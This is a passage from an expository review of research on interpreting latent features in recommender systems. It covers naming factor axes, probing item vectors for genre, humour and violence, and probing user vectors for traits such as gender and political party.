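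When the company retrains its model, axes that account for similar amounts of variation can swap or blend. Boyle writes that each choice of axes would probably be "equally interpretable", but staff would have to interpret them again each time. The company therefore rotates each new model to match a fixed reference. If Boyle is right, people's ability to name an axis is no evidence that the axis has a special status in the model. The boho axis is a convenient way to describe a region of the space, and the company has decided to keep it.

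### Explanations that users like

Designers can also build readable words into the model from the start. Loepp, Donkers and colleagues, in *Interactive Recommending with Tag-Enhanced Matrix Factorization (TagMF)*, combine ratings with tags, the short descriptions that users attach to films. In simplified form, if aᵢ lists how relevant each tag is to film i, and aᵤ lists how much each tag is estimated to matter to user u, the predicted rating is

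aᵤΘΘᵀaᵢᵀ

where Θ is a learned matrix that converts tag scores into latent features. The product ΘΘᵀ has one row and one column per tag, and an eigendecomposition splits it into independent directions, sorted by importance. Each direction comes with a weight for every tag.

*Towards Understanding Latent Factors and User Profiles by Enhancing Matrix Factorization* (Donkers, Loepp and Ziegler, 2016) lists results for five features. The first has high weights for "twist ending" (0.50) and "psychology" (0.38) and a negative one for "romance" (−0.40), and *Seven* scores high on it. The second combines "time travel", "dystopia" and "comedy", with *Back to the Future* as an example. "Violence" has a weight of −0.19 on the third feature and 0.23 on the fifth. Looking for a single violence feature would therefore miss part of what the model stores about violence.

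The tags meet Selke and Balke's demand for descriptions that come from outside the factorisation. But the model computes its item vectors from tag scores, so every feature has tag weights by construction, and would have them even if it mainly captured something that no tag describes well. Donkers and colleagues left user tests of these explanations to later work.

In two user studies, Loepp and colleagues compared a film recommender based on the method with ordinary matrix factorisation and with an interactive system that used only tags. Participants judged the method's recommendations better and more transparent, and were more satisfied with the film they chose. But they could also use the tags to steer the recommendations, so the improvement may come from control as much as from understanding. The studies measured how the system felt to use, and people can find a system transparent without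 being able to say correctly what a feature does.

*From latent factors to language* (Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues, 2025) constrains its factorisation so that each latent feature is a "user type", a list that gives every film a rating between 1 and 5. Each real user is a mixture of types, with weights that cannot be negative and add up to 1. If someone is 60 per cent a type that gives a film 4.5 and 40 per cent a type that gives it 3, the prediction is 0.6 × 4.5 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.9. The numbers can therefore be read as ratings, though a type described by 100 ratings still has no name.

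The researchers trained the model on about 3.9 million ratings of 100 films. They chose five types, partly to have enough distinct types to describe, although three types had predicted held-out ratings slightly better (an error of 0.83 stars against 0.85). They then gave a language model each type's ratings with the films' titles and genres, and it wrote a description of each type. It named them "The Epic Enthusiast", "The Thought Provoker", "The Nostalgic Visionary", "The Thrill Seeker" and "The Dark Explorer".

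Hindsight bias can affect this procedure too. The language model was told to write descriptions that were "explicit and different", and that if two were too similar, it had not distinguished them enough. It had no option to report that a type made no sense. Even so, the Thought Provoker likes "dark, psychological themes" and the Dark Explorer likes "dark, boundary-pushing themes", and a reader might not be able to tell their favourite films apart. Language models also name the features that sparse autoencoders find, so the same risk arises there.

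The 326 participants, students and staff of a French-speaking university, never judged these names. Each received three film recommendations. One group got no explanation, a second got explanations based on the user types, a third got explanations based on films they had rated highly, and a fourth got a combination. The type-based explanations did not mention types or weights. One recommended *Jurassic Park* for its "mix of epic action and deeper reflections on human ambition".

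Explanations made no significant difference to how much people liked the recommended films. Participants found the history-based explanations slightly more transparent than the type-based ones, including on whether they could broadly understand how the system works. Some complained that the type-based explanations could apply to any film or any user. But only the type-based explanations drew on the model's calculation, although the history-based ones had some relevance because the model fits a user's weights to that user's past ratings. People's sense of understanding a recommender is therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation describes what the recommender computes.

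### A hundred jokes

Every item in Jester, a joke recommender, is a joke, so a latent feature for humour as such would have the same value for every joke and could not help to rank them. Features that improve the ranking must reflect differences between jokes.

*Eigentaste* (Goldberg, Roeder and colleagues, 2001) introduced a method in which all users rate the same set of items, in this case jokes, which produces a small table without blanks. PCA reduces this table to a few components, which the system uses to group users with similar ratings and to compute recommendations quickly. The components separate people by their reactions to the same jokes. The procedure does not require anyone to interpret a component, for example as a contrast between clean and dirty jokes, and a successful recommendation would not confirm such an interpretation.

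Tests by Takács and colleagues give some indication of how much taste in jokes varies. The Jester data they used contain about 4.1 million ratings of 100 jokes by 73,421 users, on a scale from −10 to +10. Predicting each joke's average rating gave an error of 5.05 points, only slightly better than the 5.30 from predicting the same number every time. A factorisation with bias terms and five dimensions reduced the error to 4.21, and one with 100 dimensions reduced it to 4.14.

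Some of the large drop must come from user biases, since some people rate every joke highly. But the bias terms were the same in both factorisations, so the further drop to 4.14 probably comes from differences in which jokes people like. A platform's "taste for humorous content" may therefore consist of several tastes, and a model could learn one for insults without learning one for puns.

### What a name can and cannot establish

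When independent readers agree on a name, they have found a pattern in the items at one end of a dimension. How much that pattern affects a recommendation also depends on the user's vector, which readers usually do not see. Suppose readers have named the first of two dimensions "crude jokes" and have not named the second. A post has the vector (2, 0.5) and a user has (0.1, 3). The first dimension adds 0.2 to the score and the second adds 1.5, so most of the score comes from the unnamed dimension. For another user with the vector (1, 0), the whole score comes from the first dimension.

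The name given to even an important dimension may describe the wrong property. In plain matrix factorisation, an item's vector reflects only its audience, so a name based on content is accurate only as far as content predicts the audience. For example, a crude comedy that appealed only to older women would end up near their other favourites and far from *Half Baked*, another crude comedy.

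## Probing experiments on items: genre, humour and violence

A probing experiment avoids most of the hindsight bias in the naming studies, because people label the items first and a simple classifier then tries to recover the labels from the vectors alone. The usual steps are:

1. Train the recommender on ratings or engagement and freeze its vectors, so that the labels cannot influence them.
2. Obtain a label for each item from another source, for example whether a film is a comedy.
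3. Set some of the items aside as a test set.
4. Fit a classifier, or probe, on the rest. A linear probe gives item i the score w · qᵢ + b and predicts "comedy" if the score is positive.
5. Measure its accuracy on the test items and compare it with a baseline that ignores the vectors, such as always giving the more common answer.

In the earlier example, two comedies are at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and two dramas are at (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). A probe with w = (1, 1) and b = −0.5 gives both comedies a score of 0.5 and both dramas a score of −0.5, although neither dimension alone separates the genres. If a new film at (0.6, 0.5) scores 0.6 and turns out to be a comedy, the probe has passed a small test. Rotating all the vectors, including w, would not change the scores.

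Testing a probe on held-out items matters because the probe can memorise its training labels. A linear probe with 100 weights and a constant can reproduce almost any labelling of 101 films, even a random one.

### Thirteen genres

Selke and Balke appear to have run the first systematic test of this kind. They used about 10 million ratings of 8,938 films from MovieLens and took genres from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), whose staff assign them according to published guidelines. They kept the 13 genres that each covered at least 5 per cent of the films. A film could belong to several genres.

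Plain accuracy would be misleading here. Only 5.2 per cent of the films were war films, so a classifier that never answers "war" is right 94.8 per cent of the time. Selke and Balke therefore used a modified version of a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (accuracy − majority accuracy) / (1 − majority accuracy)

"Majority accuracy" is the score from always giving the more common answer. A κ of 1 means no mistakes, 0 means no improvement on the majority answer, and a negative value means the probe did worse. Horror made up 10.1 per cent of the films, so a κ of 0.56 for that genre means accuracy rose from about 89.9 to 95.6 per cent.

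The table shows results for nine of the genres, from 100-dimensional vectors and a probe that can fit curved boundaries. Each figure is an average over 20 random splits of the films into training and test sets.

| Genre | Share of films | Factorisation | With bias terms | Non-negative | Correlation baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horror | 10.1% | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Drama | 54.6% | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
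| Comedy | 38.2% | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Family | 8.4% | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Action | 16.0% | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Sci-fi | 8.6% | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Crime | 16.6% | 0.08 | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| War | 5.2% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fantasy | 8.3% | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Horror, drama and comedy were clearly readable from the latent features, while war and fantasy barely were. Selke and Balke had expected a clear-cut genre like war to be much easier to read, and concluded that the situation is "by far not as clear as claimed by the literature".

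However, their κ can be low for a rare genre even when the vectors contain information about it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 films are war films, and a probe picks out a group of 100 films that contains 40 of them. A film in that group is eight times as likely as the average film to be a war film. But "not war" is still the better guess for every film in the group, so κ is zero. The low figures for war and fantasy therefore show that the probe could not identify individual films reliably, but the vectors may still contain some information about these genres.

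Adding bias terms, which should remove most differences in average rating from the vectors, changed the results little. For comedy, κ fell only from 0.45 to 0.42, so the vectors seem to encode differences in who likes comedies.

Non-negative factors, which designers often choose because they are easier to read, contained the least information about genre in this experiment. Their average κ over all 13 genres was 0.14, against 0.25 for the ordinary factorisation.

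The last column of the table comes from a method that does not use factorisation. Selke and Balke calculated how strongly the ratings of each pair of films correlated among people who had rated both, turned the correlations into distances, and placed the films in a space that reproduced those distances as closely as possible. Overall, this baseline did about as well as factorisation, although they had expected it to be far worse. It beat factorisation on horror and nearly matched it on comedy and drama, but failed completely on science fiction. The pattern of ratings therefore contains information about genre, which several methods can extract.

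Linear probes reached an average κ of 0.20 on the same 100-dimensional vectors, compared with 0.25 for nonlinear probes, so most of the information the probes could recover was encoded linearly. Predicting a film's genre from its single nearest neighbour gave negative κ values, because the film closest to a comedy was often not a comedy.

Audience data can also contain a good deal of information about content outside film. *Mood Classification Using Listening Data* (Korzeniowski, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) reports an attempt to predict 188 moods, assigned by music experts, for 67,000 tracks. Vectors from a factorisation of listening records predicted the moods better than features computed from the audio. A model that never processes the sound of a song can therefore contain more usable information about its mood than the audio models of 2020 did.

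### Directions for "funny" and "sci-fi"

Genres are too broad to show whether a model has learned violence or a particular kind of humour. Crime, war, action and horror films can all be violent, and the κ values for these genres range from 0.05 to 0.56. Göpfert and colleagues instead used MovieLens tags and looked for a concept activation vector (CAV) for each tag.

Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors (CAVs) in 2018 to find concepts such as "stripes" inside image classifiers. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes a CAV as the direction perpendicular to a linear probe's boundary, pointing towards the examples of the concept. A simpler version subtracts the average vector of random examples from the average vector of the concept's examples.

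Göpfert and colleagues trained a 50-dimensional factorisation on 20 million MovieLens ratings, without using the tags. They kept tags only where the user had given the film at least four stars, and then chose 164 tags that many people had applied to many films. If a user had called one film "funny" and had tagged another film without using that word, the first counted as funnier than the second for that user. The CAV c minimises

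loss = Σ log(1 + exp(−c · (qᵢ − qⱼ))) + (λ/2)‖c‖²

where the sum covers every such pair, with i the tagged film and j the other. If c · qᵢ is 1.2 and c · qⱼ is 0.2, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If the scores are the other way round, it adds 1.31.

Comparing films within one user's tags allows for users who rank films the same way but have different thresholds for applying a tag. Two viewers may agree that one film is more violent than another, while only one of them would call either film "violent". An ordinary classifier would treat their tags as contradictory.

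On held-out data, the CAVs ordered 80.3 per cent of pairs correctly on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An ordinary logistic classifier scored 72.7 per cent, which Göpfert and colleagues take as a hint that users have different thresholds. But the classifier's score is the share of individual tags predicted correctly, which is a harder measure. If the scores of tagged and untagged films follow two normal curves of equal width, and the groups are equally large, a classifier that is right 72.7 per cent of the time also orders about 80.3 per cent of pairs correctly. The difference in measures could therefore explain the whole gap.

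Accuracy for some individual tags was:

| Tag | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Sci-fi | 0.905 |
| Action | 0.899 |
| Classic | 0.877 |
| Dystopia | 0.850 |
| Dark comedy | 0.822 |
| Surreal | 0.811 |
| Atmospheric | 0.793 |
| Funny | 0.775 |

"Funny" had the lowest score of the 13 tags that Göpfert and colleagues examined separately. The score was still well above chance, so the factorisation had learned something related to humour from ratings alone. But when they fitted the CAV with another ranking method, the score for "funny" dropped to 0.605, while "sci-fi" stayed at 0.906.

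The test was easier than Selke and Balke's in one respect, because it held back pairs of users and films rather than whole films. If two people had called the same film funny, one record could be in the training data and the other in the test data. The rarest of the 164 tags covered only about 50 films, roughly as many as a CAV has numbers, so some of the accuracy on such tags may come from memorising films.

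Göpfert and colleagues found another weakness when they simulated 25,000 users and 10,000 items, with a known amount of every attribute in each item. The CAVs correctly ordered 96.8 per cent of the pairs of tagged and untagged items, but their rank correlation with the true amounts was only 0.674. A CAV can separate films that people call violent from films they don't, but still be only a rough guide to how violent each film is.

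### A test with odd and even years

Göpfert and colleagues hypothesised that a model learns only attributes tied to preferences. To test this, they labelled films by whether they were released in an odd or an even year, which presumably doesn't affect anyone's preferences. The CAV for this label ordered 50.5 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 79.0 per cent for the horror genre label, 77.8 for fantasy and 73.0 for romance.

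This result fits their hypothesis but supports it less than it seems to. A linear probe could not separate odd years from even ones even if the vectors stored each film's exact release year along one direction. The films of 1994, 1995 and 1996 would lie in order along that direction, so no single threshold would work. The result does show that the method rarely finds a direction for a label with no connection to the vectors, provided that the label covers many films. A better test would use an attribute that has no effect on anyone's taste but that a linear probe could read if the model stored it.

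Comedy scored only 62.0 per cent in the same experiment, although it was one of the clearest genres for Selke and Balke. Comedies may form several clusters, which Selke and Balke's probe could separate with curved boundaries but no single direction picks out. The labelling may also have lowered the score. Göpfert and colleagues added genre labels to a random subset of the tagging records, so some comedies probably counted as non-comedies. This would affect a common genre more than a rare one.

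### Several kinds of "funny"

One viewer may use "funny" for slapstick and another for dry political satire. To test whether a method could separate such meanings, Göpfert and colleagues merged the tags "parody", "satire" and "dark humor" into one artificial tag, "funny", which had only one of the three original meanings for each user. A single concept activation vector (CAV) for the merged tag ordered 70.5 per cent of pairs correctly.

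They then allowed several CAVs per tag. The procedure divides the users into groups, fits a CAV for each group, and moves every user to the group whose CAV best matches that user's tags. It repeats these steps until the groups stop changing, which took no more than about five rounds. Accuracy on the merged tag rose to 87.4 per cent.

Some of that gain comes from the extra freedom to fit, because the same procedure raised the odd-year label from 50.5 to 59.3 per cent. "Funny" improved by 17 percentage points, nearly twice as much. The four genres, whose meanings users should mostly agree on, improved by 2 to 6 points.

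Parody, satire and dark humour therefore seem to have partly separate directions in the model. Someone who looks for a single "humour" direction may find an average of the three, or miss a kind of humour that only some users care about.

Göpfert and colleagues also fitted CAVs to the hidden layers of a two-tower network, which can represent a preference for a moderate amount of something. This raised the score for "dark comedy" from 0.822 to 0.868 with the same ranking method, but lowered the score for "funny" slightly, from 0.775 to 0.754. They suggest that many people may like dark comedy only up to a point.

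### Violence as people judge it

Tags are an indirect record of what people think, since a film may lack the tag "violent" only because nobody bothered to add it. Balog, Radlinski and Karatzoglou (2021), in *On Interpretation and Measurement of Soft Attributes for Recommendation*, asked people directly. Each participant was shown a reference film and usually ten others, all of which they had watched, and sorted the others into "less violent", "about as violent" and "more violent" than the reference. The study covered 60 attributes and 300 popular films and produced about 250,000 comparisons.

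People agreed well about violence and, to the researchers' surprise, about humour. The agreement score was 0.946 for "violent" and 0.949 for "funny", compared with 0.791 for "boring" and 0.766 for "overrated". Most pairs of films had only two judges, and such a pair scored 0.5 if the judges contradicted each other and 1 if they did not. A score of 0.946 therefore means that judges contradicted each other on roughly one pair in nine. For "overrated", they did so on nearly half the pairs, about as often as if they had answered at random.

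The poor result for "funny" in the tag experiment is thus unlikely to mean that people can't agree on which of two popular films is funnier. It may have more to do with how people use the tag, or with how the model stores humour.

Both research groups tested whether directions in a factorisation could predict these judgements. They used a rank correlation called gamma, which is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered ones, divided by the total. Pairs that a judge placed at opposite ends count double. A gamma of 0.2 means that about 60 per cent of the weighted comparisons were correct.

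| Study | Labels used to find the direction | Gamma | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balog and colleagues | Film reviews | 0.200 | 60% |
| Göpfert and colleagues | MovieLens tags | 0.199 | 60% |
| Göpfert and colleagues | MovieLens tags, several meanings | 0.388 | 69% |
| Balog and colleagues | Other people's comparisons | 0.485 | 74% |
| Göpfert and colleagues | Other people's comparisons | 0.523 | 76% |
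| Göpfert and colleagues | Other people's comparisons, several meanings | 0.667 | 83% |

The two rows for MovieLens tags average over the 36 attributes that also occur as common tags, and the others average over all 60. Neither paper lists a separate figure for "violent", but Balog and colleagues found that attributes on which people agree are easier to predict, so "violent" probably scored above their average of 74 per cent.

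The higher figures deserve some caution because the scoring favours the method. For CAVs trained on tags with several meanings, Göpfert and colleagues gave each judge the meaning that best fitted that judge's own comparisons, then scored the CAV on those same comparisons. Even random directions would score better if the best of several were picked for each judge.

The probes trained on other people's comparisons were tested on new judges but the same 300 films, so a probe could do well by memorising where each film belongs. With 25 weights, as in the vectors of Balog and colleagues, a linear fit would reproduce about 8 per cent of the variance of an arbitrary ordering. With 128 weights, the number Göpfert and colleagues chose for their work on these data, it would reproduce about 43 per cent. If the scores are roughly normal and the judges all agree, such fits would put about 59 per cent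 of pairs in the right order with 25 weights and 73 per cent with 128. Regularisation would reduce both figures. The 74 per cent from the smaller vectors is therefore stronger evidence than the 76 per cent from the larger ones.

The choice of labels also strongly affected the results. A plain text search of film reviews, which uses no vectors, reached a gamma of 0.800 at separating films that had a tag from films that did not, but only 0.110 on the human comparisons. High accuracy on a tag can come mainly from easy contrasts, such as telling a war film from a romance by its violence, whereas most of the comparisons that people made were between films that were much more alike.

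### Predicting the vectors from descriptions

Some researchers work in the opposite direction and predict the vectors from known facts about the films. Latent Factor Interpretation, a method introduced in *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering* (Datta, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2017), trains a separate model to predict each latent feature from information such as genre, director and plot keywords. It then replaces the film's real vector with the predicted one and leaves the user's vector unchanged. The resulting "shadow model" predicts ratings from facts that a person can read.

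The method measures how much a fact about a film contributes to a recommendation by replacing it with a value drawn at random from other films and averaging the change in the predicted rating. If swapping the genre of a science-fiction film lowers one user's predicted rating by half a star on average, the genre has an influence of 0.5 for that user.

Datta and colleagues trained factorisations on the 20 million MovieLens ratings. Decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about the film, approximated these factorisations better than linear formulas did. The approximation was closest for both the latent features and the ratings when they used a 50-dimensional factorisation and trees with up to five levels of questions.

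Because it had no human participants, the study tested the explanations on simulated users whose ratings followed known rules. A score from 0 to 1 measured how well the explanation recovered the rules. The comparison columns show how the same explanations scored against partly or completely random rules.

| Sets of rules | Dimensions | True rules | Partly random rules | Random rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
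| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

The explanations always matched the true rules best, but with ten sets of rules they matched partly random ones almost as well. Increasing the number of dimensions from three to eight improved the score for eight sets of rules, as expected if a short vector has to leave out some tastes. When Datta and colleagues built a factorisation by hand that contained the rules exactly, the method recovered them perfectly. This suggests that some of the errors arose because the recommender had not learned the rules.

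The shadow model can attribute effects only to facts on its list. If users respond to crude humour but the list contains only "comedy" and actors' names, those facts will appear to be the cause.

In *GenZ*, Jojic and Jojic (2025) use a language model to propose the facts instead of starting from a fixed list. They calculated 32-dimensional vectors for the films in the Netflix data and worked with the 512 most watched. At each step, a statistical model splits the films into the two groups that would most improve its current predictions of the vectors. The language model receives examples from both groups and describes the difference, for instance "not horror". A second language model checks every film against the description, and the answers become a new input for predicting the vectors.

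With 27 such descriptions, the predicted vectors of held-out films had an average cosine similarity of 0.59 with the real ones. When a language model instead suggested 50 useful questions from the task description and film titles, the best selection of them reached 0.48. For comparison, Jojic and Jojic removed all ratings of a film and added them back gradually. The film's vector needed the records of about 4,000 users to reach a similarity of 0.59 with its final position.

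The descriptions include "not primarily comedies" and, separately, the absence of "crude/raunchy" comedy. Adding the second to the first improved the predictions, which suggests that crude comedies have a different audience from comedies in general. This is the closest result in the film research to a learned taste for crude humour.

None of the 27 descriptions mentions violence directly, although the list of 50 suggested questions included "graphic/intense violence". The nearest are about war films, horror, action and films with an adult rating. These may already cover most of what a description of violence would add, so its absence doesn't show that the vectors don't encode violence. Many of the other descriptions have little to do with content and concern Oscar nominations, film series, release dates, Tom Hanks and the composer John Williams. Jojic and Jojic conclude that the vectors reflect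 prestige, particular talent and the period of a film more than similarities in story.

### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A successful probe shows that the vectors contain information about an attribute, but the attribute itself need not influence any recommendation.

In a model based on dot products, researchers can measure how much a direction matters to each user. If a film's vector moves a distance of 1 along a concept activation vector (CAV) c of length 1, the predicted score for a user with vector p changes by p · c. With c = (0.6, 0.8), the score rises by 1 for a user at (1, 0.5). For a user at (0.8, −0.6), the score does not change, so the direction has no effect on what that user sees. Göpfert and colleagues point out that CAVs allow this test and that the result would differ between users, but they did not run it.

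They used the CAVs to change recommendations. In their simulation, a user looks at ten films and either accepts one or asks for something "more funny" or "less violent". To meet a request, the system adds or subtracts a multiple of the CAV from the user's vector and offers ten new films. Over up to 25 rounds, the films came closer to what the simulated users wanted, and more accurate CAVs generally led to better results.

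This shows that moving along such a direction can usefully change a list of recommendations. In the version with real MovieLens ratings, however, the experiment used the system's own CAV as each simulated user's definition of "funny", so a real person who asked for something funnier might be less satisfied.

Even a large p · c does not prove that the user responds to the attribute rather than to something else that appeals to the same audience. To separate the two for violence, a researcher would need films that differ in violence but otherwise attract the same people, or an experiment that changes what people see.

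### Toxicity

No published experiment appears to have probed a factorisation's item vectors for toxicity. The "toxic" dimension in Kalra's worked example is an assumption, and the closest attributes examined in the film studies are violence, crude comedy and dark humour.

The closest result comes from Twitter. *TwHIN* (2022) describes user vectors learned from records of who follows whom and who engages with which tweets. Adding the vector of a tweet's author to a classifier that detects offensive tweets from their text improved detection significantly, although the vectors were trained without labels for offensive content. Follows and engagement therefore contain some information about who posts offensive tweets. But the vectors described authors, not tweets, and the test combined them with the text. The result does not show that the system had learned which readers like offensive content.

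*Predictively Combatting Toxicity in Health-related Online Discussions through Machine Learning* (2025) factorises a table of toxicity scores. A classifier produced the scores by rating the comments that each user had written in each Reddit community, and the model learned to predict the missing ones. The model's latent features describe patterns of toxicity because its training data were toxicity scores, whereas a recommender would have to infer toxicity from engagement.

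A direct test of whether post vectors encode toxicity would not need many labels. In Balog and colleagues' experiment, judgements from about 20 people per attribute were enough for nearly the best result. A researcher with access to a platform's vectors could collect such judgements for a sample of posts, fit a probe on some posts and test it on others. The baseline should include each post's average engagement, since a model without bias terms can store that in its vectors. Toxic and non-toxic posts should also cover the same topics and languages, because if most of the toxic posts were about politics, a probe could succeed just by detecting political posts.

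The results for violence and humour make it plausible that such a probe would succeed, but it could be harder with posts than with films. A star rating records whether someone liked a film, while people may click or reply out of anger. The films in these studies also had many ratings each, and several of the experiments used only the few hundred most popular titles. Most posts get far less engagement before they disappear from the feed, so their vectors are less reliable.

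## Probing experiments on users: gender, politics and other traits

Researchers can probe user vectors in the same way as item vectors, with labels such as gender or political party in place of genre. The labels come from people's profiles or from surveys and are usually not used to train the vectors. If the probe succeeds, the trait can be inferred from users' behaviour alone, even if they never told the system about it.

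### What Facebook Likes reveal

The best-known experiment of this kind used the same mathematics as factorisation-based recommenders, though it did not involve one. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, collected the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers. They built a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, entering 1 where the user had that Like and 0 elsewhere. Singular value decomposition reduced each user's row to 100 numbers. They kept only 30 for sexual orientation, drug use and parents' separation, which fewer users had reported.

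A linear probe then predicted each trait for users it had not been trained on. The results are AUC values, a measure also used to evaluate click models in advertising.

| Trait | AUC |
|---|---|
| African American or Caucasian American | 0.95 |
| Male or female | 0.93 |
| Gay or heterosexual (men) | 0.88 |
| Democrat or Republican | 0.85 |
| Christian or Muslim | 0.82 |
| Gay or heterosexual (women) | 0.75 |
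| Parents separated before the user was 21 | 0.60 |

The score of 0.85 for party is the probability that the probe ranks a random Democrat and a random Republican in the right order. Kosinski and colleagues describe this as classifying people correctly "in 85% of cases", which is easy to misread as the share of individuals whose party the probe identifies correctly.

When a trait is rare, a classifier with a high AUC can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. The researchers labelled 4.3 per cent of the men as gay, or 43 in every 1,000. If the scores of gay and heterosexual men follow normal curves of equal width and the AUC is 0.88, a threshold that picks out half of those 43 men would also pick out about 46 heterosexual men. Roughly two of every three men flagged would therefore be heterosexual.

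Fewer than 5 per cent of the users labelled as gay had liked anything explicitly gay, so the probe's predictions relied on popular Likes, such as Britney Spears, that are each only weakly informative. Users therefore could not have kept the trait private by avoiding revealing pages.

Personality was harder to predict than party or gender. The correlation between predicted and measured openness to experience was 0.43, close to the 0.50 between two sittings of the same questionnaire, but for satisfaction with life it was only 0.17. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, used Likes and status updates to predict income, with a correlation of up to 0.43. Likes were public by default, so people may have chosen some of them to show others who they were, and private viewing records may not be as revealing.

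### Gender from film ratings

*BlurMe* (Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis, 2012) had already shown that a recommender can infer gender from ratings if a fairly small number of other users have stated theirs. In *BlUrM(or)e* (Strucks, Slokom and Larson, 2019), the best simple classifier correctly identified the gender of 80.2 per cent of users in a MovieLens data set. Of the 6,040 users, 4,331 were men, so always answering "male" would have been right 71.7 per cent of the time. The classifier scores about 0.30 on the kappa scale that Selke and Balke used for genres, which is lower than their probe's score for comedy.

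That classifier read the raw ratings. Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues (2013), in *Recommending with an Agenda*, turned to a 20-dimensional matrix factorisation and gave each film a separate bias term for each gender:

predicted rating = pᵤ · qᵢ + z(i, gender)

For a new user who has not stated a gender, the method works out which gender makes the user's ratings more probable, allowing for all the vectors the user might have. A high rating for a film that women tend to rate higher than men do is evidence for "female", but weaker evidence if the user's other ratings suggest a general taste for such films.

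| Data | Trait | AUC, factorisation | AUC, raw ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | Gender | 0.827 | 0.865 |
| MovieLens | Age group | 0.825 | 0.906 |
| Ratings of 50 TV shows | Party | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| Ratings of 50 TV shows | Gender | 0.683 | 0.756 |
| Flixster (films) | Gender | 0.650 | 0.861 |

The last column comes from logistic regression on each user's full history, which did better than the factorisation throughout. The factorisation's advantage was speed, since a service that chose which films to ask about could use it to get reasonably close to the full-history results after 20 ratings, with little harm to its rating predictions. A new user would see only the usual request to rate a few films.

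However, this method learns its gender-specific bias terms from users who stated their gender, so it shows that gender can be inferred from ratings, but not that ordinary user vectors encode it.

### A gender direction in a podcast recommender

In *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias*, Beattie, Lin and colleagues (2023), all at Spotify, tested the vectors of a neural network that imitates matrix factorisation and selects candidate podcasts in a production system. They define attribute association bias as a significant association between vectors and a sensitive trait. For example, a podcast's vector may lie closer to women's vectors than to men's.

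They trained the network once with users' gender as an input and once without it. Their sample contained 9,500 women and 9,500 men in the United States, and 31,181 podcasts in English. They built a gender direction in three ways. The first compares the average vectors of women and men (the centroid direction), and the second trains a linear classifier on 6,000 women and 6,000 men. Both are ways of finding a concept activation vector. The third pairs men with women and takes the main component of the differences between their vectors.

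Before using a direction, Beattie and colleagues checked that women and men differed along it, and that both groups were related to it more strongly than chance would explain. The paired method failed one of these checks. It comes from research on language, where pairs such as "he" and "she" differ mainly in gender. The researchers had no natural pairs of users, so they matched men and women at random, and a random man and woman also differ in many tastes.

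One measure of a podcast's association with gender is its average cosine similarity to the women in the sample minus its average similarity to the men. If the averages are 0.25 and 0.15, the podcast scores +0.10, a lean towards women. A second measure is the podcast's cosine similarity to a gender direction. Both were applied to true-crime podcasts, whose listeners are mostly women, and sports podcasts, whose listeners are mostly men.

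| Measure | Gender as input | Gender removed |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's accuracy on new users' vectors | 99.3% | 82.9% |
| Association summed over true-crime podcasts | 90.9 | 74.0 |
| Association summed over sports podcasts | −521.3 | −406.6 |
| Gap between genres, in standard deviations | 1.81 | 1.78 |
| Average similarity to centroid direction, true crime | 0.138 | 0.129 |
| Average similarity to centroid direction, sports | −0.234 | −0.209 |

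The 99.3 per cent is unsurprising, since the probe could largely recover what the engineers had put in. The important result is the 82.9 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent that guessing would score on a sample with equal numbers of women and men. Most of the remaining information presumably comes from users' listening, though the network still received other user data, some of which may correlate with gender.

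Beattie and colleagues conclude from the sums that sports podcasts have a much stronger association with gender than true-crime podcasts. By that measure, the sports association is nearly six times as strong. But a sum grows with the number of podcasts, and their figures imply about 3.4 times as many sports podcasts as true-crime ones. By average similarity, the sports association is about 1.7 times as strong.

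Removing gender reduced the sums by about a fifth but hardly changed the gap between the genres relative to the spread of scores. The result also depends on the direction used. Along the linear classifier's direction, true crime's association with women rose from 0.132 to 0.182.

A classifier could also predict listeners' gender from podcast vectors. Given only the average vector of a user's top three podcasts, it was right 83.2 per cent of the time when the network had used gender as an input and 82.9 per cent when it had not. Without gender as an input, the classifier mistook more men for women (23.7 per cent, up from 15.7) and fewer women for men (11.3 per cent, down from 17.9). Another team that reuses the podcast vectors in a different model could therefore introduce gender into it unintentionally.

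Beattie and colleagues chose these two genres because their audiences were known to be lopsided. The study shows that the method detects a strong association, but it does not measure how common such associations are among other podcasts.

### Training a model to hide a trait

Since leaving out the label does not remove the trait, some researchers train the model to hide it. Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022), in *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, worked with a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of networks: an encoder compresses a user's history into a vector, with some random noise, and a decoder predicts the user's items from it. They added a third network, the adversary, which tries to predict gender from the vector. The adversary learns to reduce its own error, while the encoder learns to reduce

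recommendation loss − λ × adversary's loss

so it benefits when the adversary fails. In practice, one ordinary training run does both. The correction that would help the adversary passes back to the encoder multiplied by −λ, and so pushes the encoder the opposite way.

They froze the trained model and trained a new network, the attacker, to predict gender from the model's vectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for women and men, so guessing scores 0.5 even when most users are men. NDCG measures ranking quality from 0 to 1.

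| Data | Model | Attacker's balanced accuracy | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Ordinary | 0.707 | 0.621 |
| Films | Adversarial | 0.572 | 0.593 |
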